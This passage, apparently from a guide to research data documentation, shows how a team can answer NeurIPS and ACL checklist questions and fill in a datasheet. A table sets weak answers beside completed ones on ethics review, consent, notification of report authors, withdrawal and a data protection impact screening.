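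The team can also use the record to answer conference checklists. On the NeurIPS checklist, it can answer "N/A" to question 15 and cite the ethics office's determination. It should also explain in the paper why it didn't ask the reports' authors for consent. For ACL's question B4, it can answer "yes" and refer to its description of the search and the sample.

The datasheet has more room. The weak answers below resemble many published ones.

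| Question | Weak answer | Completed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did an ethical review take place? | Not needed, because the data are public. | The university's ethics office determined on 14 September 2026 that the project involved no human subjects. It confirmed this on 20 October, after the team deleted four accident reports. |
| Does the dataset relate to people? | No. | Yes. The 893 reports contain recommendations whose authors readers could trace. A random 300 of the 4,200 statutes and policies contained no names, but up to about 42 of the 4,200 could (95% confidence). |
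| Did the team notify the individuals? | N/A | The institute emailed about 700 report authors and published a notice for everyone else. |
| Did they consent? | N/A, public data. | No. The institute relies on legitimate interest. Three authors objected, and the team removed their reports. |
| Can they withdraw consent? | N/A | There is no consent to withdraw, but anyone can ask the institute to remove information about them. It replies within a month. |
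| Did anyone analyse the impact on data subjects? | No, because there are no personal data. | The institute screened the project on 21 September 2026 and found one of nine criteria met, so it did no full DPIA. It had excluded 300 judgments and 200 individuals' responses, which would have raised the score to three. |

The weak answers are right about ethics review and the DPIA, but only by luck. The team could have given the same answers if it had kept the 300 judgments.
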